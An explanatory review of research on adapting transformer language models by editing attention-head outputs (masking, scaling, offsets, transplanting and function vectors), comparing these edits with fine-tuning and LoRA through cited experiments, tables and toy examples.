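# Can a transformer be adapted to a task by editing its attention-head activations?

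## What attention heads do and how their activations can be edited

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. The usual way to adapt a trained model to a particular task, such as spotting phishing links, is fine-tuning, which changes the weights by training the model further on examples of that task.

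Since 2023, several research groups have tried a smaller intervention than fine-tuning. They leave the model's weights unchanged and edit the output of its attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, while the model runs. They switch heads off, scale their output up or down, add a fixed vector to it, or replace it with output recorded on a different prompt. One method sets 512 numbers in a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Whether such a small change can replace fine-tuning depends a good deal on how a transformer layer adds together the outputs of its parts.

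### The residual stream

For every token, the model keeps a running vector, usually a list of several thousand numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, and later work on attention heads has largely adopted their account. Each layer reads the residual stream, computes something from it and adds the result back. No layer overwrites the stream, so a later layer can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative.

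A layer has two parts. Its attention heads, often between 16 and 64 of them, work in parallel and draw on other tokens. A feed-forward layer (many papers call it an MLP) then processes the vector at each token on its own. Every head, in the description of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), reads from the residual streams at the current and earlier positions and writes only to the current one. To do so it first compares the current token with each token it can read and turns the comparisons into attention weights, which are positive numbers that sum to one. From each of those tokens it also computes a shorter value vector, often 64 or 128 numbers long. It then averages the value vectors, weighting each by its attention weight, and the average is the head's output, r. Finally a matrix W, the head's output projection, converts r back to the full width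 of the residual stream. For a layer with n heads this gives:

x′ = x + W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + Wₙrₙ

x″ = x′ + F(x′)

Here x is the old state at a token, F is the feed-forward layer, and x″ is the new state. As in most papers on the subject, the formulas omit layer normalization, which rescales the vector before each part uses it.

Engineers usually write the attention step as a single product, stacking the outputs of all heads into one long vector and multiplying it by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that if this matrix is cut into blocks, one per head, the product becomes the sum above. They otherwise studied toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward part, but this identity is algebraic and holds for models of any size. Editing a single head is sensible because its contribution is a separate term in the sum. One can remove or alter that term without affecting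 the other heads in the same layer, although the change does reach every later layer that takes the sum as input.

### Three quantities that go by the name of activation

Papers on attention heads use "activation" to mean attention weights, output vectors or importance scores. Attention weights show which tokens a head draws on. The output vector is what the head contributes. This is the usual meaning of "head activation", and it is what most editing methods change. An importance score estimates how much a head matters for a task. For example, *Supervised Fine-Tuning Achieve Rapid Task Adaption Via Alternating Attention Head Activation Patterns* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2024) computes a gradient-based score for each head. Papers also differ in where they take the output vector. *LOFIT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) takes it before the output projection, while *Function Vectors in Large Language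 Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes it afterwards.

A head can attend strongly to a token and still contribute almost nothing, because its output also depends on the value vectors. Many heads place most of their attention on the first token of a text. If that token's value vector is close to zero, so is the head's output. The output is also negligible when a head spreads its attention over several tokens that all have tiny value vectors. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 measures of inactivity across 14 models. They zeroed the heads each measure identified as inactive and checked accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On average, they could zero more than 12% of heads and keep accuracy within 1% of the original. The best measure for eight of the 14 models was the size of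 a head's output relative to others in its layer. Attention to the first token, the older criterion, missed more than 7% of the inactive heads.

The same researchers found that fine-tuning barely changes the distribution of their scores, while Zhao and colleagues report marked shifts in head importance after fine-tuning. Both results can be right, because a head may write a vector of the same size as before but matter more to the answer if the rest of the model uses that vector more.

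### Four edits and a toy example

All four edits replace a head's ordinary output r with something else before the model adds it to the residual stream.

| Edit | What replaces r | What one has to choose for each head |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | m · r, with m equal to 0 or 1 | on or off |
| Scaling | (1 + β) · r | one number β, or one for each component of r |
| Adding an offset | r + v | one vector v, the same for every input |
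| Transplanting | r*, the head's output in another run | which run or runs to copy from |

Masking is the crudest of these edits. *AHAMask* (2025) trains an on/off switch for every head in language models that take audio input, so that a model carries out a task without written instructions. Scaling is a gentler version of masking. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (Oikarinen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) learns one β per head, starting each at zero so that training begins from the unedited model. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) is an early and influential method that uses offsets. Its v is a direction in the head's output space associated with truthful answers, multiplied by the typical spread of the head's outputs along that direction and by a strength that the user sets.

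Transplanting comes in two forms. Todd and colleagues average a head's output over many prompts that demonstrate a task, then substitute the average while the model reads a prompt with scrambled examples. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) instead takes the replacement values from a matching clean run. The researchers injected a signal into a model and replaced the outputs of selected heads with those from that run, and the model more often answered that there was nothing to report. Replacing fewer than 5% of heads was enough to produce this effect in each of three models. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "ablation" for removing a component and "activation patching" for substituting its values.

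To compare the edits, suppose the residual stream has two coordinates and starts at (0,0). The model answers "yes" if the first coordinate ends up larger and "no" if the second does. We ignore the feed-forward layer. Head A writes (2,0) and head B writes (0,3). Adding these to the stream gives (2,3), so the model answers "no".

- Masking B leaves (2,0), and the answer becomes "yes".
- Doubling A gives (4,0) + (0,3) = (4,3), again "yes".
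- Adding the offset (2,0) to A's output also gives (4,3) and "yes".
- If B wrote only (0,1) on some other prompt, transplanting that output gives (2,1), which is "yes" as well.

Suppose A writes (0,0) on a different input, so the sum is (0,3). Doubling A's output then has no effect, but the offset still changes the sum to (2,3). That isn't enough to change the answer here, though an offset of (4,0) would be. Scaling therefore has an effect only when the head's output is nonzero. In experiments by Yin and colleagues, learned scales identified useful heads better than learned offsets did. They suspect the restriction on scaling helps by leaving less room for overfitting, since scaling can only amplify or suppress what the model learned in pretraining.

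### How much "no weights changed" means

Advocates of activation editing often present it as an alternative to changing weights. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that steering, their term for additive edits to internal activations, should be a separate category because it changes behaviour locally and reversibly without updating parameters. This is a fair description of how people run these methods, but whether the resulting model counts as having unchanged parameters is partly a matter of how the edit is classified.

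Scaling can be built into the weights. Since W(1 + β)r equals [(1 + β)W]r, one can multiply the head's output projection W by 1 + β once and then run an ordinary transformer. Oikarinen and colleagues note that this removes any extra computation when the model is used. If each component of r has its own scale, one multiplies the matching column of W by that scale. Masking a head is the same as setting its output projection to zero.

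An offset v can be built into the layer's bias, a constant vector that the layer adds to its result, because W(r + v) equals Wr + Wv and Wv is the same for every input. Li and colleagues observed that the offsets add up to one constant vector per layer, however many heads receive one, and they released a version of Llama 2 with this vector built in. A transplanted average can also be built in if the edit applies at every token. The head's part of W is set to zero and the projected average is added to the bias. *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) describes a newer method, SITE, which blends each head's current output with a fixed vector taken from example prompts. This is equivalent to scaling the output and adding an offset.

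Some edits cannbe merged into the weights this way. A bias acts at every token, so it cannot replace a vector added only at the last token of a prompt. Fixed weights also cannot reproduce transplanted activations that vary from run to run.

The two families also overlap beyond these exact cases. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors as one formula, in which a layer turns its input h into (W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb). A steering vector changes only the bias b. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) finds that small shifts to a feed-forward layer's input and small changes to its weights alter the output through the same terms, except for one that only the weight change produces. A shift after the layer can make up for the missing term.

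### The methods to beat

What separates these methods, then, is how few numbers they change and where. Full fine-tuning may change every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original matrices and trains a small correction to some of them. For a matrix W the correction is the product BA of two thin matrices, and their shared inner dimension, the rank, controls the size. A square matrix of width 3,072 has about 9.4 million entries, while a correction of rank 1 has 6,144. Oikarinen and colleagues give these totals of trainable numbers for two of the models they used:

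| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 1,235,920,896 | 8,190,736,512 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 106,496 | 479,232 |
| One scale per head | 512 | 1,152 |

Offsets tend to require training fewer numbers than LoRA but more than single scales. Yin and colleagues train about 12,000 numbers when they add vectors to a tenth of the heads in a model with seven billion parameters. Like head edits, LoRA is reversible, because a user can keep its correction in a separate file and remove it at any time.

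In-context learning is another point of comparison. The user puts a few worked examples in the prompt, such as "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", and the model continues with "late", without any change to its weights. But every prompt is longer, and the results vary with the wording and order of the examples, as Ostermann and colleagues point out. In-context learning also helps researchers judge how much a head edit has taught a model. If the model can already do a task from examples, an edit that makes it do the task without them has probably not taught it much.

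### Teaching, eliciting and storage

That last point is the first of two disputes over what a successful edit means. Fine-tuning might give a model an ability it lacked, or it might bring out one it already had, which researchers call elicitation. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions for the distinction, on the grounds that evaluations of a model's capabilities and safety depend on it. Li and colleagues had reason to think of their offsets as elicitation, because on a test of common misconceptions, simple classifiers reading the model's internal activations were about 40 percentage points more accurate than the model's own answers.

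The number of parameters needed to train a behaviour seems to depend on how close it is to the model's existing habits, which is related to whether the model has the ability but is not the same thing. The fact that an edit changes only a few hundred numbers is therefore some evidence, but not proof, that it adds no new skill. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes experiments that trained limited shares of a LoRA correction on Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model from Google. Training 5% of the correction's parameters brought out expressions of distress, which the researchers already knew the model could produce, about as well as training all of them. Getting the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in nearly every sentence, took at least 25%, although Gemma could presumably already write Greek.

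The other dispute is about localization, the claim that a skill resides in particular components. The toy example gives reason to be cautious about this claim. Adding (2,0) to head A changed the answer to "yes", but adding it to head B would have had the same effect, because the answer depends only on the sum of the heads' outputs. Masking B also changed the answer to "yes", although B held nothing in favour of "yes".

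Researchers therefore use a random-head control, in which they repeat the edit on the same number of randomly chosen heads. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this control for entrainment, a model's tendency to be swayed by whatever text is in its prompt. Masking 2–4% of heads, selected for their part in entrainment, lowered the average entrainment score to 0.05, while masking as many random heads left it at 2.01, practically the same as in the unedited model. By contrast, when Yin and colleagues trained offsets on random heads, average accuracy came within about four points of what their selected heads achieved, so most of the benefit did not depend on finding the right heads.

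## What fine-tuning does to attention heads

Research on ordinary fine-tuning provides part of the case for editing attention heads. If fine-tuning works mainly by changing how much each head contributes to a task, setting those contributions directly might achieve the same result without training the weights. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues compared three models before and after fine-tuning and concluded that a model adapts to a task by activating the heads needed for that task. They did not edit any heads. Other researchers have copied head outputs from a fine-tuned model into the original model, which comes closer to testing whether editing can replace training.

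### A score for every head

Zhao and colleagues count a head as activated if it influences the model's output on a task. To estimate the influence, they start from the head's attention matrix Γ, a table of its attention weights with a row for each token and a column for each token it can draw on. They combine this with the gradient of the loss. The loss L is the size of the model's error on an example, and the gradient ∂L/∂Γ gives, for each attention weight, how fast the error would change if that weight changed slightly. The head's score averages the product of the two over the N examples of a task:

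score = (1/N) Σᵢ Γᵀ ∂L(xᵢ)/∂Γ

A head scores high if it puts a lot of attention on some token and the error is sensitive to that attention. A task's activation pattern is the table of these scores, with one row per layer and one column per head.

The formula is closely related to head scaling. Suppose a head gives two tokens attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the gradients of the error with respect to these weights are −0.2 and 0.5. Multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding the products gives −0.18 + 0.05 = −0.13. This is also the rate at which the error changes as we scale up the head's whole output, because that output is an average of value vectors with these weights. Making the output 10% larger should therefore lower the error by about 0.013. This estimate is reliable only for small changes, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if we switched the head off or added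 a large vector to its output.

### What changed in three models

The models were Llama3-8B and the older OPT-6.7B, both from Meta, and Google's Gemma-7B. Four of the seven tasks involved maths or code: school maths problems (GSM8K), harder maths (MATH), Python code (CodeSearchNet) and maths problems that the model solves by writing code (SGSM). The other three, HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC, tested reasoning about ordinary text.

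Zhao and colleagues first measured how unevenly the scores were spread across the heads. They used the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all heads score the same and close to 1 if one head has nearly all of the total. They also computed the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and the kurtosis, which is high when a few heads have extreme scores.

| Model | Gini, before → after | Coefficient of variation | Kurtosis |
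|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.50 → 0.33 | 1.19 → 0.71 | 95 → 40 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.48 → 0.38 | 1.71 → 1.23 | 241 → 131 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.42 → 0.38 | 1.06 → 0.82 | 51 → 24 |

Every measure fell in every model after fine-tuning. Kurtosis stayed above 3, the value for a bell curve, so a few heads still dominated. The patterns for different tasks also became less alike, and the tasks formed two groups, one of maths and code and the other of text reasoning.

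The researchers then asked whether the pattern of a complex task is a combination of simpler ones. For each head, they took the change in its score on SGSM and fitted it as a weighted sum of the changes on other tasks:

ΔAP(complex) = α₁ ΔAP(basic 1) + α₂ ΔAP(basic 2) + … + error

Here AP is the activation pattern and each α is a fitted weight. GSM8K and CodeSearchNet together gave the best fit, accounting for 97% of the variation across heads (R² = 0.97). In a second dataset, the patterns for instructions that call for only logical reasoning or only programming together accounted for 95% of the variation in the pattern for instructions that call for both.

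Zhao and colleagues also compared copies of each model saved during training and found that the patterns changed most within the first steps. OPT-6.7B, the weakest of the three models, showed the largest changes, especially on MATH. They infer that a model with more relevant knowledge from pretraining needs fewer examples to adapt.

### Choosing training data by activation pattern

Zhao and colleagues used the patterns to select data for further fine-tuning in two experiments. The first used MathBench, a set of 358 school maths questions in Chinese, on which Llama models are fairly weak. They used 100 questions for training and 258 for testing. The regression picked out two sources of related data, GSM8K and a collection of factual Chinese dialogues called RefGPT. The researchers mixed these in proportion to the fitted weights, trained on the mixture and then on the 100 MathBench questions.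 For comparison, they averaged five runs that mixed the same two sources in random proportions.

| Model | No training | 100 questions only | Random mix first | Fitted mix first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 28.68% | 31.78% | 33.82% | 36.82% |
| Llama2-7B | 29.07% | 36.43% | 34.51% | 40.70% |
| Llama3-8B | 50.39% | 52.33% | 51.16% | 55.03% |

The fitted mixture scored highest in all three models, but the margins are small for a test of this size. For Llama3-8B, the gain from 52.33% to 55.03% is seven questions out of 258, and the standard error of a single score is about three percentage points. The random mix is the fairer comparison because it involves the same amount of extra training, and the fitted mixture beat it by three to six points.

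In the second experiment they treated one science subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, as private data that a developer could not obtain. They used a few questions from that subject to find the questions in other subjects with the most similar activation patterns. Training Llama-7B on the 500 closest matches raised its average accuracy over maths, physics, chemistry and biology from 30.0% to 39.1%, compared with 34.7% after training on 500 random questions. Llama3-8B rose from 56.8% to 57.5% with the selected questions and fell to 56.2% with random ones. The selected questions gave better results than random ones in all nine comparisons. Random selection is a weak baseline, though, and a simpler rule, such as picking questions with similar wording, might have worked as well.

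### From a changed pattern to an edit

The experiments support the idea that activation patterns carry information about tasks, but they don't show whether setting a pattern by hand would adapt a model. Zhao and colleagues fully fine-tuned every model, so any weight could change, and they acknowledge that they did not study how individual heads' activation levels affect performance. A head's score depends on a gradient that passes back through all later layers, so a change in a later feed-forward layer can raise the score of a head whose output has not changed. The pattern after fine-tuning may be a by-product of adaptation rather than its cause.

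The paper's summary that changes in "a few parameters" can reshape the pattern has a similar problem, because the number of trainable parameters was not small, even though training took few steps.

The first table is also hard to reconcile with "selective" activation. If fine-tuning picked out a few heads for each task, the scores would probably become more concentrated, but they became more even. The researchers' explanation is that activation rises across many heads while the differences between tasks grow. However, none of their three statistics can show a rise, since all of them stay the same if every score doubles. The lower correlations between tasks are better evidence of selectivity.

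The R² of 0.97 is hard to judge without knowing how much the patterns of any two tasks have in common. SGSM and GSM8K both consist of maths word problems, and some of the change may come with any fine-tuning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide a related comparison in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, which studies circuits, the subsets of a model's components and connections that account for particular behaviours. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, and compared the result with the circuit for two-step sums such as (61 − 45) × 45. The two shared 470 of their 1,000 most important connections. But the circuits for the two separate kinds of arithmetic already shared 357, and the addition and subtraction circuit shared 286 with the circuit for continuing a number sequence. Composition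 explains some of the overlap, and much of the rest is common to arithmetic in general.

Fine-tuning on a small amount of data does not always change which heads matter. *Exploring the Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) estimated each head's causal effect on English-to-Chinese translation in LLaMA-2-7B. It found that further pretraining on a billion tokens markedly changed which heads were important, while supervised fine-tuning on a set of translations left them almost unchanged. Causal effect is a different measure from a gradient score, so this finding and the gradient-based one can both be right, but the causal measure is more relevant to editing.

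### Copying head outputs from a fine-tuned model

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct test in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*. They studied entity tracking, the ability to follow which properties belong to which things in a text. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, for example "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the", which the model should complete with "apple". Guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time.

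The researchers compared the base model, Llama-7B, with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was fine-tuned on user conversations. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic data, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning. Both arithmetic models were much better at the box task than Llama-7B, although the task has no obvious connection to arithmetic.

To find the heads responsible, Prakash and colleagues replaced signals between heads in Llama-7B with signals from a scrambled prompt and noted which replacements most reduced the probability of the right answer. Pruning left a circuit of 72 heads. They tested this circuit by replacing the outputs of all other heads with their averages, while leaving the feed-forward layers in place. They then repeated the test with the same 72 heads in each fine-tuned model. As a control, they built ten circuits of 72 randomly chosen heads.

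| Model | Whole model | The 72 heads | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.00 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.01 |

The heads that perform the task in the base model evidently still perform it after fine-tuning. They recover 88% or more of each fine-tuned model's accuracy, although this figure somewhat overstates their contribution, because the base model already had most of that accuracy. The original 72 heads account for seven of the 16 points that Goat gained over Llama-7B. A fresh search for circuits in Goat and FLoat found 175 heads in each, roughly the original set plus about a hundred more.

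Some heads in the circuit collect information about the prompt's layout, others use it to compute the position of the correct object in the list, and a third group passes that position to the end of the prompt. The final group, the Value Fetchers, looks up the object at that position and writes it into the residual stream. Prakash and colleagues established most of these roles by replacing head outputs with those from altered prompts and checking whether the answer changed as predicted. The roles were the same in all four models.

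They then ran Goat or FLoat on a prompt, recorded the outputs of one group of heads, and substituted them for the outputs of the same heads in Llama-7B on the same prompt. With the Value Fetchers' outputs, Llama-7B matched the full accuracy of the fine-tuned model. It also improved substantially with the outputs of the heads that pass on the position. These results are notable because fine-tuning could have changed how the model represents positions and objects so much that Llama-7B could no longer use the substituted outputs.

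This is good evidence that head outputs can carry the benefit of fine-tuning. It is weaker evidence that a head edit can replace fine-tuning, because the method needs the fine-tuned model to process every prompt first. The Value Fetchers also come last in the chain, and their output contains the object the model is about to name, so copying it is close to copying the answer. Transplanting the positions is more informative because Llama-7B still had to look up the object itself. The base model was already right two times in three, so fine-tuning improved an existing ability here. Prakash and colleagues note that they studied only one task and three fine-tuned models.

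*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) also offers some evidence of this continuity. It examines why models give in to hints in multiple-choice questions and traces the effect to a few heads that attend to the hinted letter. In base models, the strongest of the corresponding heads already ranked first or second for attention to that letter within a fixed band of layers. This shows only where the heads attend, because the researchers did not patch single heads in the base models.

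Even a successful transplant does not show where training changed the model. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a component can appear critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier layers. They therefore copy a head's weights from the tuned model into the base model, using the matrices that form its queries (which help set its attention weights) and project its output. Everything before the head stays unchanged, so the head can restore the behaviour only if its own weights make the difference. For instruction following, this method identified components in early layers as the likely source, while many heads in middle layers collected and passed on their signals. They measured success by how closely the base model's internal state aligned with a direction for instruction following, which is an indirect measure of whether the model follows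 instructions.

### When the base model starts out weak

Entity tracking is a favourable case for the view that fine-tuning strengthens mechanisms the model already has. Wang and colleagues instead chose arithmetic tasks on which their models did badly. On addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, for instance, full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18.3% to 79.2%. The components in the circuits stayed largely the same during training, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. The researchers take this as a challenge to the view that fine-tuning keeps the old circuit and adds a few parts.

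Part of the contrast comes from how heads are counted, since a head stays in the circuit as long as at least one of its connections does. The result still matters for head editing because training can change how one later component uses a head's output without changing how the others use it, whereas an edit to that output affects all of them.

Wang and colleagues also used their findings to improve LoRA by giving a higher rank to the five layers whose connections had changed most. Accuracy on the same addition and subtraction task was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. Knowing where the changes occurred was therefore useful, but finding out requires fine-tuning the model once.

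### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

More recent studies look at models trained to reason through maths problems step by step. Many of them use GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) argue in *Thinking Sparks!* that fine-tuning produces new reasoning heads. They extracted circuits from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B before and after training and listed the heads that appeared only afterwards. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions added 34, and a version distilled from a larger reasoning model had 32. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added only 19 or 20, depending on the dataset, and heads entered and left the circuit during training as the reward rose and fell. However, the researchers built each model's circuit from text in that model's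 own style, so a head could appear in the list simply because it responds to phrases such as "Okay, so I have this problem".

They also tried to reproduce the effect of fine-tuning by editing activations. In the original model, they amplified the heads that training had brought into the circuit, without changing any weights. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on three maths tests, of which AIME is the hardest.

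| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.3 | 38.5 | 56.0 |
| Fine-tuning heads × 1.3 | 0.0 | 37.3 | 58.2 |
| GRPO heads × 1.3 | 3.3 | 30.1 | 60.2 |
| GRPO heads × 0.5 | 3.3 | 42.1 | 63.0 |
| After GRPO training (best early results) | about 20 | about 43 | about 67 |

Scaling the heads up improved MATH but hurt AMC and AIME. Scaling the GRPO heads down by half improved MATH even more, and also improved AMC. AIME has only 30 problems, so its drop from 13.3% to 3.3% is a difference of three problems. The MATH results are stronger evidence, and they suggest that a head's appearance in the circuit after training doesn't reliably indicate whether to scale it up or down. Park and colleagues used one factor for a whole group of heads, which is cruder than learning a separate scale for each, and they report no comparison with scaling random heads.

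Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, tested the choice of heads in another way. They ranked heads by the size of the gradient on their weights, then ran reinforcement learning on half of them. On maths problems, Qwen3-4B improved from 42.4% to 56.9% with the top half, 53.3% with a random half and 50.8% with the bottom half. The top half beat the bottom half in every setting. But in the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, a random half did better on maths than the top half, 38.6% against 36.7%. Random heads also did well with learned offsets. The rankings for maths, coding and instruction following were fairly similar, which suggests that many heads are important for most tasks. This does not contradict the finding that patterns grow apart during fine-tuning, because Shi and colleagues ranked the heads before training.

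The clearest evidence that training can bring out an existing ability comes from Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. Qwen3 models can write out long reasoning before they answer (thinking mode) or, when the prompt contains an empty reasoning block, answer without it (non-thinking mode). The researchers applied GRPO only in non-thinking mode. Qwen3-8B's accuracy on 90 AIME problems in that mode rose from 17% to 43%, still well below the original model's 74% in thinking mode. Its answers grew longer and contained more remarks like "wait", and its internal activations moved 56% of the way towards those of thinking mode, measured along the direction that separates the two modes.

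A small number of heads keep the original model in its non-thinking mode. Zhu and colleagues stopped the 5% of heads that attend most to the empty block from attending to it. In Qwen3-8B, this closed 72% of the gap between the two modes' next-token predictions, while blocking the same number of random heads closed 3%. They then replaced the output of one head at a time in the original model with that head's output in the trained model. A single head produced 44% of the activation shift that training had caused in Qwen3-8B, and 54% in Qwen3-1.7B. The heads with the largest effects were among those that attend most to the empty block.

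These tests of single heads measured internal activations on fixed text. To test accuracy, the researchers exchanged a larger part of the state between the original and trained models, an eight-dimensional slice of the residual stream in all but the last layer, while the models wrote their answers. Giving the trained model the original's values lowered its accuracy from 41.1% to 24.4%, which removed 75% of the gain from training in that experiment. Giving the original model the trained model's values raised its accuracy from 18.9% to 30.0%, half of the gain. Exchanging a random slice of the same size removed none of the gain from the trained model and transferred 10% of it to the original. The exchange explains what training did, but it can't yet replace training because, as with entity tracking, it requires both models to process the same text.

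## Function vectors: moving a task from one prompt to another

Todd and colleagues copy head outputs between prompts within a single model, so they don't need a fine-tuned one. They record the outputs once, on prompts with worked examples of a task, and condense them into one vector, called a function vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream makes the model perform the task on a prompt with no examples. The method requires no training because the vector is built entirely from averages of the model's own head outputs.

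### Building a vector for antonyms

The researchers began with a cruder test. They gave GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, prompts containing pairs of opposites, and averaged the whole residual stream in layer 12 at the last token of each prompt. When they added this average to the residual stream for prompts containing only a single new word, GPT-J produced the word's opposite 24.3% of the time. The residual stream therefore holds some information about the task, along with much that is unrelated. Since attention heads must have moved the task information there from the examples, Todd and colleagues looked for the heads responsible. For antonyms, their method works as follows.

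1. Run the model on 100 prompts, each with ten pairs such as "hot: cold" and "tall: short" followed by a new word, such as "fast:". Record every head's output at the last token, where the model is about to write "slow", and average it over the prompts. Call this average ā (taken after the output projection).
2. Make prompts with shuffled answers, such as "hot: short, tall: cold, fast:". These examples no longer show a consistent relation, and the model becomes less likely to answer "slow".
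3. Run a shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its ā. The rise in the probability of "slow" is the head's effect on that prompt. If the probability goes from 0.20 to 0.25, the effect is 0.05.
4. Repeat this for every head, on 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks. The mean of all these effects is the head's average indirect effect. Keep the heads with the highest values, which in GPT-J means ten out of 448.
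5. Add up the ten heads' averages for antonyms to get the function vector, v = ā₁ + ā₂ + … + ā₁₀.
6. Give the model a prompt with no examples, such as "good:", and add v to its residual stream at the last token, so that x becomes x + v. Todd and colleagues do this about a third of the way through the model, at layer 9 of GPT-J's 28. The remaining layers run as usual, and the model should answer "bad".

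Step 4 averages over tasks, so the same ten heads are used for antonyms, French translation and capital cities, and only the averages ā differ. Even the most influential head in GPT-J raised the probability of the right answer by only about 0.05 on its own.

On prompts with examples, these heads attend mostly to the examples' answers ("cold", "short"). *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that a function vector is roughly a weighted sum of smaller vectors, one per example, with weights set by the heads' attention. It also finds that the heads attend more to examples that leave no doubt about the task.

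### How well the vectors work

Todd and colleagues built more than 40 simple tasks, nearly all with answers of about one word, and focused on six: antonyms, capitalizing a word, capital cities, English-to-French translation, past tenses and plurals. The table gives average accuracy on these six.

| Model | Heads used | No examples: without → with vector | Shuffled examples: without → with vector |
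|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 10 of 448 | 5.5% → 57.5% | 39.1% → 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 50 of 2,816 | 6.7% → 57.1% | 32.5% → 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 100 of 5,120 | 8.2% → 83.8% | 52.3% → 96.5% |

Averaging the whole residual stream, as in the first test, gave GPT-J only 9.5% accuracy without examples, so selecting heads made a large difference. On 34 further tasks, function vectors reached 46.1% accuracy in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. They also worked in ordinary sentences, though they worked better in some prompt formats than in others.

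These percentages count only questions that the model answers correctly when it sees ten examples, so the 57.5% average is the share of GPT-J's few-shot ability that the vector restores. Including the other questions changed the results very little. Scores varied widely between tasks. In GPT-J, the vector for capitals scored 83.2%, the one for antonyms 48.2% and the one for past tenses 19.7%, while vectors for synonyms and for the sentiment of film reviews had little effect.

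The choice of heads matters much more for function vectors than for the learned offsets of Yin, Ye and Durrett, which worked nearly as well on random heads. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) built vectors from ten random heads in GPT-J and got at most 1% of answers right. Training can find a useful vector for almost any head, but averaging a head's activations can capture only information that is already in them.

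### Does the vector just list possible answers?

A function vector might work just by making certain words more likely. To check, Todd and colleagues passed the vectors through the model's final step, which turns a residual stream into probabilities for the next token. The top tokens for the capitals vector were Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London and Madrid, so that vector favours typical answers. For the antonyms vector they were "lesser", "counterpart", "wrong", "negate" and "destroy", which suggest reversal but would rarely be the right answer.

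They then constructed substitute vectors that were required to match the real ones only in the probabilities they gave to the top 100 tokens. The substitute for capitals scored 58.1%, compared with 83.2% for the real vector, but the one for antonyms scored only 4.8%, compared with 48.2%. A list of likely answers thus accounts for much of the capitals vector's effect but hardly any of the antonym vector's. Matching all 50,000 tokens gave 29.0% for capitals and 39.6% for antonyms. These last figures are harder to interpret, because matching so many probabilities nearly determines the direction of a vector with about 4,000 entries, but not its length.

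The antonym vector can't work by shifting one word's representation onto another's. If it did, then hot + v = cold and cold + v = hot, which together give 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero. The layers after the insertion must therefore find the opposite. Consistent with this, vectors added in roughly the last third of the model had almost no effect. Applying the capitals vector to "South Africa" raised the log-probability of "Pret", the beginning of "Pretoria", by 4.7 and that of "London" by only 1.3.

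In a small enough model, though, the vector may convey little more than the type of answer. Adler and colleagues used a variant of the method to extract a capitals vector from GPT-2 small. With the vector added, the model answered all 120 test questions with a capital city, but only one was correct. The same model gets 54% of capitals right when the prompt includes examples.

### Adding and subtracting tasks

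Todd and colleagues also tested whether vectors for simple tasks combine into vectors for more complex ones. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first item (Italy), another is to name its capital (Rome), and a third is to copy the last item (France). To name the capital of the last item (Paris), they computed:

v(last, capital) = v(last, copy) + v(first, capital) − v(first, copy)

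The table compares such sums in GPT-J with vectors extracted directly from examples of the combined task. It includes all questions, including those the model gets wrong even when given examples.

| Task for the last item | Ten examples in the prompt | Extracted vector | Sum of vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the capital | 32% | 15% | 60% |
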